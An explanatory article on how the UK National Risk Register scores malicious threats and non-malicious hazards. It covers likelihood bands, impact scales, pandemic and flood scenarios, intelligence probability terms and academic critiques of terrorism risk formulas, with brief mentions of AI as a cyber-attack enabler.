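# National risk registers: how they score malicious threats and non-malicious hazards, and where AI fits

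## What national risk registers are and how they divide risks

A national risk register is an official list of the serious emergencies that a country should plan for. Typical entries include floods, pandemics, power failures, terrorist attacks and armed conflict. For each one, a government usually describes a scenario, estimates how likely it is and how much harm it would do, and notes what responders would need to cope. Many countries publish a register or carry out a similar national risk assessment, according to *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), an article from the Business Continuity Institute, a professional body for people who plan for disruption. The United Kingdom has published its register since 2008 and has explained its method at some length.

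National risk registers include both non-malicious hazards, such as storms, and malicious threats, such as bombings. UK officials estimate the likelihood of hazards and threats in different ways and over different periods, and then plot both on the same chart.

### The public register and the classified assessment behind it

The UK's National Risk Register (NRR) is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA), in which the government assesses the most serious risks to the country and its interests overseas. Officials use the NSRA to plan for the worst of these risks. According to the Cabinet Office's *About the National Risk Register*, some people outside central government also see it, including local resilience forums, which are partnerships of emergency services, councils and health bodies. England has 38 of these forums, and each produces a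 community risk register for its area. Cumbria's priorities, for instance, include fuel deliveries to rural communities and coping without satellite navigation.

The NRR is for people who plan for emergencies but may have no access to the classified version: businesses (including those that run power, water and transport networks), charities that help in a crisis, and academics who might challenge the government's reasoning. Households get their advice from a separate government website. The Cabinet Office, which coordinates this work for the UK government, stressed in *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) that the register is a planning tool and not a prediction. Take-up is patchy, with just over 40% of organisations consulting country or industry registers when they look ahead for risks, according to the BCI.

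Officials start an entry by asking experts inside and outside government what could go badly wrong on a national scale. They then give each risk an owner, the department or agency responsible for assessing it and planning for it, which is normally the department that handles the subject day to day. The Cabinet Office calls this the lead government department in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026). The owner works from a reasonable worst-case scenario, the worst plausible form of the risk excluding highly unlikely variations. Examples include a two-week river flood in a large urban area that cuts off electricity and telecommunications for several weeks, and a pandemic in which half the population falls ill. The owner scores the scenario from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and impact, and panels of outside and government experts then challenge the result. The full assessment that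 the government finished in autumn 2022 drew on 25,000 pieces of data.

The government does not publish all of this. The Cabinet Office wrote that it had left highly sensitive information out of the 2023 edition in only a small number of cases, for national security or commercial reasons. *Risk assessment methodology*, its explanation of the 2023 scoring, describes grouping the most sensitive risks by theme and plotting each group at the average of its members' scores. "Conventional attack on infrastructure" is one such group. The table of changes in the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) shows that the group's likelihood score fell from 4 to 3, but not which scenarios within it changed.

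The register has changed a good deal since the first edition in 2008. The 2020 edition still listed long-running problems, such as serious and organised crime, alongside sudden emergencies. The biggest change came in August 2023, when the public register first followed the structure, content and method of the NSRA, after a two-year review that included outside challenge from the Royal Academy of Engineering. That edition also dropped the long-running problems and lengthened the period for judging non-malicious risks to five years. The January 2025 edition was the first to draw on what the government calls a dynamic NSRA, in which officials can update a risk as often as the evidence requires. The latest edition, published on 14 July 2026, has seven new risks by the Cabinet Office's count, including interference in the democratic process and cyber attacks on water infrastructure, data infrastructure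 and police systems. It no longer includes the disruption of Russian gas supplies, because the UK now relies on them less. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives the total as 95 (87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios), up from 89 in the previous edition.

### Threats and hazards, acute and chronic

The most important division for scoring is by intent. A malicious threat is a risk that arises because someone means to do harm, such as terrorism or a cyber attack. A non-malicious hazard is a risk with no hostile intent behind it, such as a flood, a disease outbreak or a technical failure. Hazards also include those caused by human error or business failure. Among the hazards in the 2025 register are the accidental release of a dangerous pathogen from a laboratory, the insolvency of companies that supply critical public services, and a technological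 failure at a major retail bank.

The government also divides risks by how they unfold. An acute risk is a discrete event that may need an emergency response. A chronic risk is a continuing problem that gradually erodes security, the economy or ways of life, and it calls for policy changes more than an emergency response. The NRR now covers only acute risks. The UK government's *Chronic risks analysis*, first published in July 2025, covers 26 chronic risks, including artificial intelligence.

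Both acute and chronic risks can be malicious or non-malicious. Floods and terrorist attacks are both acute, but only terrorist attacks are malicious. Climate change is chronic and non-malicious. Organised crime is deliberate, but the Cabinet Office classed it as chronic in 2023 and removed it from the register for that reason. The NRR is therefore not a full list of either the deliberate or the accidental harms that the UK might face.

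Acute and chronic risks also overlap, although separate documents cover them. Climate change makes floods and wildfires more frequent and more severe, and a pandemic would kill more people if antibiotics no longer worked against the bacterial infections that follow it. Under the UK government's current rules, risk owners must show at every update how chronic risks contribute to the acute events they are responsible for.

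### What the themes contain

The 2025 edition sorts its risks into nine themes. The table below shows the number of risk summaries listed in the edition's contents pages and how their titles compare with the definitions above.

| Theme | Summaries | Examples | Malicious or non-malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | 19 | Explosive devices in public spaces; cyber attack on electricity infrastructure | Malicious |
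| Cyber | 3 | Cyber attacks on health and social care, transport, and telecommunications | Malicious |
| State threats | 3 | Cyber attack on a retail bank; total loss of transatlantic cables | Malicious, though the title of the cable entry names no attack |
| Geographic and diplomatic | 2 | Disruption of Russian gas supplies to Europe; disruption to global oil trade routes | Unclear from the titles |
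| Accidents and systems failures | 31 | Rail accident; failure of the national electricity transmission system | Non-malicious, with at least one exception |
| Natural and environmental hazards | 14 | Storms; drought; severe space weather | Non-malicious |
| Human, animal and plant health | 8 | Pandemic; foot and mouth disease | Non-malicious |
| Societal | 3 | Public disorder; industrial action | Unclear from the titles |
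| Conflict and instability | 5 | Attack on a NATO ally; deliberate disruption of UK space systems | Mostly malicious |

Most entries in the register are clearly either malicious or non-malicious, but the themes are only a rough guide to which. The accidents and systems failures theme includes one clearly malicious entry, "malicious drone incident". It also includes radiation exposure from "transported, stolen or lost goods", which could result from a theft by someone who didn't know the goods were radioactive. Strikes are deliberate, but strikers usually don't intend to harm the country. The conflict and instability theme includes nuclear miscalculation between other states, which would involve both hostile governments and a mistake. The UK government accepts that several risks could sit under more than one theme.

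The 2026 edition adds another mixed case, an entry on democratic interference. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, the entry covers attacks on election infrastructure and the intimidation of candidates, which are deliberate. It also covers the deterioration of the online information space, which could happen with or without a hostile actor.

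### Why the government scores the two kinds differently

The main official reason is that the available evidence differs. For a storm or an industrial accident, the department in charge can use data, modelling and expert analysis. An attack depends on someone's decision, and past frequency may be a poor guide to that. Assessors therefore weigh the intent and capability of possible attackers and the vulnerability of their targets, then combine the three into a single percentage.

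The other reason is that malicious threats "can change much more quickly", as the UK government puts it. UK officials therefore judge the likelihood of a malicious risk over two years and of a non-malicious one over five. In 2023 the Cabinet Office said that officials can assess non-malicious risks with confidence over a longer period. This is convincing for a river with decades of measurements, but less obviously right for a hazard that depends on fast-changing technology. One such hazard is "digital resilience failure", which the government added in 2026 after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike caused a global IT outage in 2024. The systems involved could change considerably within five years, even if nobody intends harm.

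Secrecy is the official reason for withholding some entries and averaging the scores of others. The published method does not give it as a reason for estimating the likelihood of threats differently from that of hazards. However, secrecy does make threat scores harder for outsiders to check, because the national security exemption applies mainly to threats.

### Planning for consequences, whatever the cause

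In all-hazards planning, the government tries to prepare for the consequences that many risks share, whatever caused them. Despite the name, this covers threats as well as hazards. Many different events can cause mass casualties, contaminate ground or disrupt essential services, so the government keeps general capabilities, such as national stockpiles and expert response teams, that it can use in any of them. The Cabinet Office describes the NSRA as a "cause-agnostic basis for planning". On this view, the register need only be a representative sample of emergencies, good enough that a country ready for those listed would also be fairly ready for one that nobody had thought of.

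How well this works in practice is disputed. In November 2026 the House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) described current resilience plans as largely out of date. The committee objected that the plans deal with one crisis at a time, such as a power outage or a cyber attack, and not with several that happen together or trigger each other. The government had responded to a similar concern that March in *National Security* (Jarvis, 2026), a Cabinet Office minister's written answer to a parliamentary question. Jarvis stated that the government encourages policy makers to look for linked and compound risks at every update.

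A more basic difficulty is that the likelihood scores depend on the cause of an event, while the plans do not. If a large city loses its drinking water, hospitals, schools and care homes need tankers and bottled water whether a main has burst or a hacker has shut down the pumps, so planners can do much of their work without knowing the cause. But an official estimating the likelihood must first decide whether the event is an accident or an attack, because that determines what counts as evidence and whether the estimate covers the next five years or the next two. The 2026 register therefore has separate entries for water infrastructure failure and for a cyber attack on water infrastructure, the second of which is new.

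One response would be to pay less attention to causes. After the 2023 edition, the trade publication Professional Security suggested that if the list of risks was going to keep growing, it might be time to concentrate on generic consequences and how to prepare for them. That would suit emergency responders, who have to deliver water whatever caused the supply to fail. It would be less useful for prevention, because replacing old pipes doesn't protect the supply from hackers. A government with a limited prevention budget needs some idea of which cause is more likely, so it has to estimate the two separately.

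## How the UK scores non-malicious hazards

Pandemics are among the most serious hazards in the register. In the 2026 edition, the UK government gives a pandemic the highest impact score, 5 (catastrophic), and a likelihood score of 4, which means a 5–25% chance over five years. The pandemic entry is a convenient example of the scoring procedure because health officials have published an unusual amount of detail about this kind of scenario, and because Covid-19 severely tested an earlier version. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* (2024) describes that version's faults at length.

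### Writing the scenario

The Department of Health and Social Care is responsible for the pandemic risk, and its officials decide how severe the reasonable worst-case scenario should be. *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a House of Lords committee report, describes such a scenario as a subjective judgement that falls somewhere between the most likely outcome and the worst possible one. The department consults outside experts, other departments, the intelligence agencies and industry. Independent expert groups then review the scenario before the department scores it.

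The government's 2026 summary of the pandemic scenario describes an unknown pathogen that spreads around the world, causes symptoms in up to half the population, and greatly increases demand for health and social care for several years. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA)'s *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), which applies a method similar to the register's to 22 health risks, gives a fuller version, an influenza scenario adapted from the 2025 register. A new strain reaches the UK and spreads before preventive measures can stop it. Over two years and several waves, 33.5 million people fall ill. About 1.3 million of them (4%) need hospital care, and about 335,000 of those in hospital (a quarter) need the highest level of critical care. The economy loses £1.9 trillion, and children miss 270 million days of school.

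To build a scenario, the agency's analysts list the forces that will shape the risk over the next five years, such as health technology and people's behaviour, and assume that each develops in a way that makes the outcome bad. Some of these assumptions are more pessimistic than others. In the agency's separate coronavirus scenario, 100,000 people die in the first year, but an effective vaccine takes only about three months to develop and start rolling out. In 2020 that took most of the year. A scenario with a slower vaccine would presumably be worse and still quite plausible, so the "worst case" depends heavily on which assumptions the analysts choose to make pessimistic.

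### Turning evidence into a likelihood band

The department next estimates the chance that the scenario will happen at least once in the next five years (two years for malicious threats). It then converts the percentage into one of five likelihood bands. The yearly figures below are conversions that assume the same chance every year.

| Likelihood score | Chance over five years | Equivalent yearly chance |
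|---|---|---|
| 5 | Over 25% | More than about 1 in 18 |
| 4 | 5–25% | About 1 in 100 to 1 in 18 |
| 3 | 1–5% | About 1 in 500 to 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | About 1 in 2,500 to 1 in 500 |
| 1 | Under 0.2% | Less than about 1 in 2,500 |

The boundaries rise roughly fivefold from one band to the next. The top band starts at only 25% because every risk in the assessment is relatively unlikely, as the UK government explained in 2023. A likelihood score from the 2019 assessment doesn't mean the same as one from 2026. In 2019 one extra point meant a tenfold increase in likelihood, according to the House of Lords committee, and officials looked only two years ahead.

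Pandemics are common enough to estimate their likelihood roughly from history. In a briefing published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, officials told the health secretary appointed in 2018 that the chance of a pandemic in any year was 3%, because there had been three in the 20th century. That is about 14% over five years, well inside the band the government uses now. The UKHSA counts four influenza pandemics in the past 100 years, which would give about 18% over five years.

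This count treats every pandemic as if it were as bad as the worst-case scenario, but the swine flu pandemic of 2009–10 was far milder. If only one pandemic in four were as bad as the scenario, the five-year chance would drop to about 5%, at the bottom of the band. On the other hand, a count of influenza pandemics leaves out Covid-19.

Official estimates may also disagree with each other. In *Pandemic odds top 25% as UKHSA flags respiratory infections as biggest threat*, Le Net (2026) reported for GB News that the UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) puts the chance of an influenza or coronavirus pandemic above 25%. If that is right, the agency chose a higher band than the one the government published in the register about a month later. Different definitions could explain part of the gap, since the agency has a separate coronavirus scenario in which far fewer people fall ill.

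#### Long, short and missing records

River flooding is easier to estimate because engineers have measured many rivers for decades. Analysts can fit a statistical curve to the recorded peaks to estimate how often a flood of a given size should occur. A flood with a 1 in 100 chance each year has a 4.9% chance over five years, and one with a 1 in 500 chance has about 1%. Both figures fall in the 1–5% band, where the UK government places river flooding on its 2026 chart, so an estimate can be quite inaccurate without changing the score. Past floods are an imperfect guide because the climate is changing, so analysts also need models of future rainfall. The Environment Agency estimates that the number of properties at risk of flooding in England could rise from 6.3 million to 8 million by 2050.

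Severe space weather is harder to score. Eruptions on the Sun can send out particles that disrupt satellites and radio signals and cause damaging currents in power grids, but the biggest storms are so rare that the record contains very few. If scientists have seen one storm of the relevant size in 160 years, the 95% confidence interval for the frequency of such storms runs from one every 29 years to one every 6,300 years. The chance of one in the next five years could then be anywhere from under 0.1% to about 16%, a range that spans four of the five likelihood bands. The government's choice of the 5–25% band must therefore depend a good deal on physical models and experts' judgement.

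Some technical failures have no real precedent. The closest event to the register's "digital resilience failure" is the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, but the digital outage in the register, as Infosecurity Magazine describes it, is much worse and shuts down communications, emergency services, transport, border control and financial systems. Officials can study near misses and foreign cases, as they did for the entry on a national power outage, which used lessons from the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal. They can also model how one fault would cause others. But someone still has to turn an expert's opinion into a percentage. The UKHSA does this with a yardstick from intelligence analysis that links phrases such as "highly unlikely" to ranges of probability. Such an estimate has a lot in common with an estimate of an attack, except that it doesn't have to account for anyone's intentions.

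The agency excluded "Disease X", the World Health Organization's term for a future pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen. It decided that its method was not suitable for an entirely hypothetical threat, and it expects that such a disease would resemble one of its existing scenarios. Yet the government scored an unknown pathogen in the 2026 register at 5–25%. These positions are compatible because officials can estimate the chance of another pandemic from how often new diseases have caused them, even without any record of the particular disease. This works only if the next pandemic is comparable to earlier ones. Officials scoring a new kind of technical failure must also decide which past events, if any, are similar enough to count.

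### Scoring the impact

The department then scores the harm that the scenario would do. It gives a score from 0 to 5 for each of seven dimensions:

- human welfare, including deaths, injuries, illness and the need for evacuation or shelter
- essential services, such as healthcare, schools, food, water, energy and transport
- the economy, including lost working hours
- the environment
- security, including the effect on the police, armed forces, borders and courts
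- behaviour, including public outrage
- international relations, including breaches of international law and the displacement of people

The scores mainly reflect harm within the UK, even if the event happens abroad. The UK government published these example thresholds in 2023 (the casualty ranges overlap slightly in the original).

| Impact score | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
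| 1 (minor) | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 (limited) | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3 (moderate) | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 (significant) | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5 (catastrophic) | Over 1,000 | Over 2,000 | Tens of billions |

The pandemic scenario far exceeds the top thresholds. The 2019 version assumed 820,000 deaths, but an event that killed 1,001 people would also score 5 for deaths. In *Written evidence (RSK0092)* to the House of Lords committee, Sam Hilton argued that such capped five-point scales play down the most extreme risks. His criticism seems right for anyone who uses the scores to set priorities, but the cap matters less to someone planning for a single risk, who can read the scenario itself.

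The government then combines the seven scores into one, and the method matters most for a hazard that does one kind of harm very severely. In 2023 the government wrote only that it combined the scores. In its 2026 guide it adds that the most severe consequences drive the result. The UKHSA averages its own, slightly different measures. If a hazard scored 5 for human welfare and 2 for each of the other six dimensions, a simple average would give 2.4, a fairly limited impact, while using only the highest score would give 5. The choice hardly matters for a pandemic, because so many of the scores would be high.

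Impact scores can also change when officials learn more about knock-on effects. In 2026 the government raised the impact score for a water infrastructure failure to 5, after further analysis suggested that the effect on essential services would be much greater than it had thought.

### Confidence ratings and expert challenge

Officials give each likelihood and impact score a confidence rating. The rating reflects the quality of the evidence, the assumptions in the analysis, and outside events that could change the result. On the chart for an individual risk, lines extend from the plotted point to show the uncertainty. The UKHSA uses a similar system, with no arrow for high confidence, an arrow into the next band for moderate confidence, and an arrow across two bands for low confidence.

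These ranges can be very wide. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the government puts the likelihood of a digital outage at 1% to over 25% and its impact at moderate to catastrophic, which covers three of the five bands on each scale. In the 2023 edition, the lines showing these ranges appeared on the pages for individual risks but not on the main chart, so the estimates for a well-measured flood and a largely hypothetical computer failure looked equally certain there.

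Experts from industry, charities, universities, local bodies and government then challenge the assessment. In 2023 the government listed their tasks as adding or correcting information, pointing out uncertainty, resolving inconsistent impact scores, improving how officials explain impacts, and identifying long-term trends. In the procedure the House of Lords committee described, the department's chief scientific adviser also reviews each assessment. The government's chief scientific adviser, the deputy national security advisers and committees that include ministers then approve the whole set.

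Experts can challenge an assessment without changing much. In October 2013 Mark Walport, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the prime minister that officials used the risk assessment unevenly when deciding how to prevent emergencies. He raised the point with the Cabinet Office twice more in 2014, and later told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that he was "beginning to sound like a broken record".

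### One influenza scenario, and then Covid-19

Before 2020 the national assessments contained only two worst-case scenarios for infectious disease in people, an influenza pandemic and a much smaller outbreak of some other new disease. The Inquiry published the figures.

| Assessment | Deaths in the influenza scenario | Deaths in the other new disease scenario |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
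| 2016 | 750,000 | 101–1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

The health department modelled the smaller outbreak on SARS, a coronavirus that spread to several countries in 2002 and 2003 without becoming a pandemic. Its scientific advisers had considered another outbreak of that size probable, but warned that they could not estimate the likelihood or impact of a larger one. No scenario covered a coronavirus that spread as easily as influenza. Officials assumed that plans for an influenza pandemic would work for any other pandemic. The Inquiry accepted that it was rational to include both scenarios, but called it a fundamental error to leave out a pandemic caused by a new pathogen. It rejected the claim that nobody could have foreseen Covid-19, because SARS and the related disease MERS had already shown that coronaviruses could cause dangerous outbreaks.

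The two scenarios also made different assumptions about countermeasures. The 2019 influenza scenario's estimate of 820,000 deaths assumed none, because officials said their effect would depend on the virus. The estimate of 200 deaths from other new diseases assumed that basic contact tracing would bring the outbreak under control. The Inquiry concluded that officials had treated mass illness in a pandemic as inevitable, and so had not thought enough about testing, tracing and isolation. Officials had also not assessed the side effects of countermeasures. In 2022 an official board called this a significant gap, noting that lockdown was partly responsible for a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020.

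Katharine Hammond, who ran the Cabinet Office unit behind the assessments from 2016 to 2020, defended the approach to the Inquiry. She said that nobody could plan for everything, that the aim was to build capabilities and adapt them quickly, and that the unit did not have the capacity to prepare several pandemic scenarios. Her argument has some merit, since five scenarios for each of the around 90 risks in the register would mean about 450 assessments. But it holds only if the capabilities can be adapted quickly, and a country that has planned for mass illness without planning for mass testing can't create a testing system in a few weeks. The government could also write extra scenarios for only the few risks that would do the most damage.

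The Inquiry recommended that the government stop relying on single worst-case scenarios and assess a wider range for each kind of risk, including what could prevent or reduce the harm. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, based on a 2021 review of the method, had already recommended using a range of scenarios to explore uncertainty.

Before the Inquiry reported, the government had already replaced the influenza scenario with a more general pandemic scenario in its 2022 assessment. The Inquiry welcomed this but considered the work unfinished. In its January 2025 reply, the government said it had reviewed and strengthened its risk assessment and brought in more outside challenge. The Inquiry had also wanted the Cabinet Office to take over from individual departments in preparing for emergencies that affect the whole of government. In the UK government's *Module 1 Implementation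 Update*, ministers instead kept the lead departments and gave the Cabinet Office a stronger role alongside them, arguing that duplicated responsibilities would cause confusion.

The public documents suggest that the government has only partly moved away from using a single scenario for each risk. The register can include several scenarios for one risk if their effects or the plans for them would differ greatly, which is why coastal, river and surface water flooding appear separately. The 2026 register still has a single pandemic entry, although the government notes that the share of people who fall ill could be higher or lower than half. The UKHSA now has separate scenarios for influenza and coronavirus pandemics. Both viruses spread through the air, and the agency acknowledges that the lack of pandemic scenarios for other routes of infection may skew its results. Officials may consider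 more variations in the classified assessment.

### Extreme but unlikely risks

In 2021, the House of Lords committee found that the assessment was biased against low-likelihood, very-high-impact risks, and that scoring likelihood and impact could give false confidence about which risks deserved priority.

Several features of the method could produce such a bias. Officials leave highly unlikely variations out of each scenario by definition. In 2014 and 2016 they also excluded any risk with less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening in five years, and in 2019 any with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance over one to two years. The cap on impact adds to the problem. A hazard with a 0.1% chance of killing ten million people would cause 10,000 deaths on average, while one with a 10% chance of killing 2,000 would cause 200. Both would score 5 for deaths, but the first would score only 1 for likelihood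 and the second 4.

The Royal Academy of Engineering advised the government not to set priorities mainly by likelihood, because officials often can't estimate it with much confidence. It recommended looking at impact and at how well prepared the country is, and the Inquiry agreed. But without some idea of what is plausible, a government would have no reason to prepare for a solar storm before an asteroid strike. Very small probabilities are the hardest to estimate, so a sensible compromise would be to use likelihood as a rough filter, then compare the remaining risks by how much harm they could do and how much of it preparation could prevent.

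In the UK government's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), ministers agreed with the spirit of the committee's report. The committee's work also informed the review that led to the 2023 register, and the separate analysis of chronic risks later resolved another of its complaints. The return to a five-year period in 2023 raises the percentages for rare and common hazards alike, so it does little to reduce the bias. In its 2026 guide, the government still chose the most significant risks by likelihood and impact together. The list nevertheless includes a national power outage, which the government describes as low in likelihood but catastrophic.

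## How the UK scores malicious threats

Officials score the impact of a malicious threat, such as the cyber attack on water infrastructure in the 2026 register, on the same seven dimensions as a hazard, but they estimate its likelihood differently.

### Intent, capability and vulnerability

Under the method the UK government published in 2023 and kept in the 2025 edition of its risk register, officials judge whether anyone intends to attack, whether those people are capable of it, and how vulnerable the target is. A hostile state might have hackers who could shut down a water company's pumps but see no advantage in doing so outside a war. An extremist group might want to shut them down but lack the skill. Either would do less damage if the company's staff could still run the pumps by hand.

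The Cabinet Office's *2019 National Security Risk Assessment* (2019) defines a malicious risk as one that a human individual or group has "a specific intent" to carry out. The definition mentions only human actors, so it doesn't settle how to classify damage that an AI system causes but no person intended.

The department that owns the risk is responsible for the score but relies heavily on others' knowledge. In 2019 the Cabinet Office said that malicious scores rely on intelligence and expert judgement. The published method doesn't specify who makes each of the three judgements. Presumably the intelligence agencies know most about intent and capability, while the department and the companies that run the infrastructure know most about its weaknesses.

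In 2019 the same judgements also helped to decide whether an attack entered the assessment. An attack could qualify without meeting the 1 in 100,000 likelihood threshold if there was credible evidence that someone had the intent and capability to carry it out and that the UK was vulnerable to it. Requiring such evidence is a sensible way to exclude far-fetched plots, though it could also exclude an attack by a foreign state that has the capability but has not yet shown any intent.

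### How words become percentages

Intelligence analysts usually express likelihood in words. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) says that most of their judgements don't come from quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. But one reader might take "unlikely" to mean 5% and another 40%, so analysts use a probability yardstick, which gives an approximate percentage range for each of seven terms. The yardstick also discourages them from writing that something "might happen", which doesn't tell readers how likely it is.

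The yardstick comes from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, the official responsible for analytical standards. The table below compares it with the register's slightly different version.

| Term | Range in the analysts' guidance | Range in the register | Register's likelihood score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to about 5% | 0–5% | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Highly unlikely | About 10–20% | 5–25% | 4 |
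| Unlikely | About 25–35% | 25–35% | 5 |
| Realistic possibility | About 40% to under 50% | 40–50% | 5 |
| Likely or probable | About 55–75% | 55–75% | 5 |
| Highly likely | About 80–90% | 80–90% | 5 |
| Almost certain | About 95% to under 100% | 95–100% | 5 |

An attack that analysts call "unlikely" can get the highest likelihood score in the register, because the top band starts at 25%.

The bottom of the scale is a bigger problem because "remote chance" covers three of the register's five bands. An analyst who uses the term could mean a 4% chance or a 0.1% chance. The UK government states that the final score starts as a percentage, but it doesn't explain how officials convert "remote chance" into a specific percentage.

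This may help to explain why, as the Cabinet Office reported in 2019, malicious risks tended to sit towards the right of the chart, where the more likely risks are. The Cabinet Office attributed this to the method used for intelligence assessment but did not go into detail. If officials took the middle of the "remote chance" range, 2.5%, an attack would score 3 even if its true likelihood were far lower. The pattern was still visible in 2025, when eight of the eleven points listed under terrorism scored 4 or 5 for likelihood, compared with a handful of the 30 points for accidents and systems failures. The pattern does not prove a bias, because terrorist attacks may simply be more likely than dam collapses.

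Analysts also rate their confidence in each judgement, as officials do for hazards. This rating is separate from likelihood. Analysts with good sources inside a group might be highly confident that an attack has only a remote chance of happening, while analysts who know almost nothing about the group might give the same estimate with low confidence. In 2019 the Cabinet Office said confidence was typically lower for malicious risks than for hazards, especially hazards with a long and reliable record.

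### Combining the three judgements

The UK government has not published a formula for turning the three judgements into one score. It says only that officials balance intent against capability and vulnerability, and that the three are then "collated together". This could mean multiplying probabilities, looking up a combination in a table, or having a panel discuss the evidence until it agrees on a figure.

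The choice of how to combine the scores could make a large difference. A group might be determined to attack a very vulnerable target but have almost no ability to do it. If officials scored each factor from 1 to 5, the scores might be 5 for intent, 5 for vulnerability and 1 for capability. The average is 3.7, which looks fairly worrying. The lowest score is 1, which seems closer to the truth because an attack needs all three factors.

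As an example with invented figures, suppose there is a 40% chance that someone will try to shut down a city's water supply in the next two years, and a 30% chance that an attempt will succeed. The chance of a successful attack is 40% × 30%, or 12%, which falls in the 5–25% band and scores 4. Success means causing the harm in the reasonable worst-case scenario, so an attack that stopped one pump for an hour would not count. The government may not calculate scores this way.

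If better hacking tools doubled the chance of success to 60%, the overall likelihood would also double, to 24%. That is still in the 5–25% band, so the score would stay at 4 and the chart would not change.

Better tools might also lead more people to attempt an attack. In 2026 the UK government noted that AI can make cyber attacks faster and lower the barrier to entry. If the chance of an attempt rose from 40% to 50% as well, the overall likelihood would be 30%, and the score would rise to 5.

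The score also depends on how many attackers officials consider. If three groups each had a 12% chance of carrying out the attack, and their decisions were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is about 32%. An official who assessed only the most dangerous group would score the attack 4 instead of 5. The Cabinet Office gave a related warning in 2019 that choosing one scenario to represent many variations can hide their cumulative risk. Its example was animal diseases, where an outbreak of any particular disease may be unlikely but an outbreak of at least one is much more likely.

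### Why officials look only two years ahead

The likelihood of an attack can change quickly because any of the three judgements can. A government may become hostile after a war breaks out, a criminal group may buy a tool it could not have built, and a newly discovered software flaw may expose thousands of companies until they fix it. Defenders can also reduce the risk quickly, for instance by arresting plotters. Officials therefore kept the two-year period for malicious threats in 2023.

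The UK government used to assess some risks much further ahead than it does now. Before 2019 it produced two assessments, one of domestic emergencies over five years and one of broader national security risks over 20 years. The Cabinet Office combined them in 2019 so that it could compare malicious and non-malicious risks directly for the first time.

Scores can change considerably between editions. Between January 2025 and July 2026, the UK government raised its estimate of the likelihood of deliberate disruption to UK space systems from 1–5% to 5–25%, and raised the impact score for terrorist attacks in publicly accessible places from moderate to significant. These increases don't necessarily mean that the world became more dangerous, since the government also said that further evidence had strengthened several of its assessments of state and terrorist threats.

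A two-year assessment period can delay warning of attacks that take longer to prepare. If a foreign state needed five years to prepare an attack, officials could correctly give the attack a very low likelihood for the first three. By the time the score rose, a water company might have too little time to replace its control systems. Frequent updates don't solve this, because each one still looks only two years ahead. The period also affects how to read the scores, since a 12% chance over two years is a higher yearly risk than a 12% chance over five.

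### Attackers who adapt

The main technical objection to this kind of scoring comes from a debate about terrorism in the United States. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, several methods for deciding which US infrastructure to protect used the formula "risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence". Threat is the probability of an attack (40% in the water example), and vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds (30%).

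*Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence” for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks* (Cox, 2008) argued that such methods can direct money to the wrong places, partly because the factors are not independent. Suppose the water company's defences are weak half the time, when an attack has a 50% chance of success, and strong the rest of the time, when it has a 10% chance. The average is still 30%. But attackers who can tell the difference will wait until the defences are weak, so the chance of a successful attack is 40% × 50% = 20%, not 40% × 30% = 12%.

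The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, cited Cox's article in a review of risk analysis at the Department of Homeland Security. They warned that the pitfalls in such tools are sometimes minor but at other times might invalidate the results.

Attackers, unlike natural hazards, may also react to the risk assessment itself. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, imagined experts ranking five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking might avoid the top two, which the defenders have probably prepared for, and the bottom two, which may be too hard. The middle one then becomes the most likely. Another attacker might trust the experts' view of which attack would work best and choose that one, so even a random ranking would come true.

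#### Keeping the estimates secret is not enough

In another of Brown and Cox's examples, the attacker never sees the defender's estimates. The attacker can try plan A, with a 30% chance of success, or plan B, with a 60% chance. Either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, reducing its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, reducing the death toll of each to 200,000.

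A simple analysis would lead the defender to protect heavily against plan B, which looks like the attacker's better option, and do nothing about plan A. This is risky because the attacker may be able to investigate before choosing. If the attacker finds out that B would fail, A is the only option left. The table gives the expected number of deaths, calculated from Brown and Cox's figures.

| What the attacker can find out first | Heavy protection against B | Light protection against both |
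|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work (choosing A if both would) | 342,000 | 144,000 |

Heavy protection against B is best only if the attacker can't learn anything useful. A defender who doesn't know what the attacker can learn might prefer light protection against both, because the worst result is then 144,000 expected deaths, compared with 342,000 under heavy protection against B. Brown and Cox recommend this kind of robust decision, which limits the worst expected loss across a range of probabilities.

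Historical data can mislead for a similar reason. In another invented example, type B attacks are the greater weakness, even though 46% of type A attacks have succeeded and only 11% of type B attacks. Elite attackers succeeded in 50% of their type A attacks and 91% of their type B attacks, while ordinary attackers succeeded in 5% and 10%. The overall rate is higher for type A because elite attackers carried out most of the type A attacks and very few of the type B ones. Someone who looked only at the overall rates would strengthen the defences against A, which would push attackers towards B.

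#### The case for using probabilities anyway

Brown and Cox were responding to *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), in which Ezell and colleagues defended these methods. In the passages Brown and Cox quote, Ezell and colleagues call expected consequences a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk. They also argue that a probability always depends on what the person estimating it currently knows, whether the event is an earthquake or an attack.

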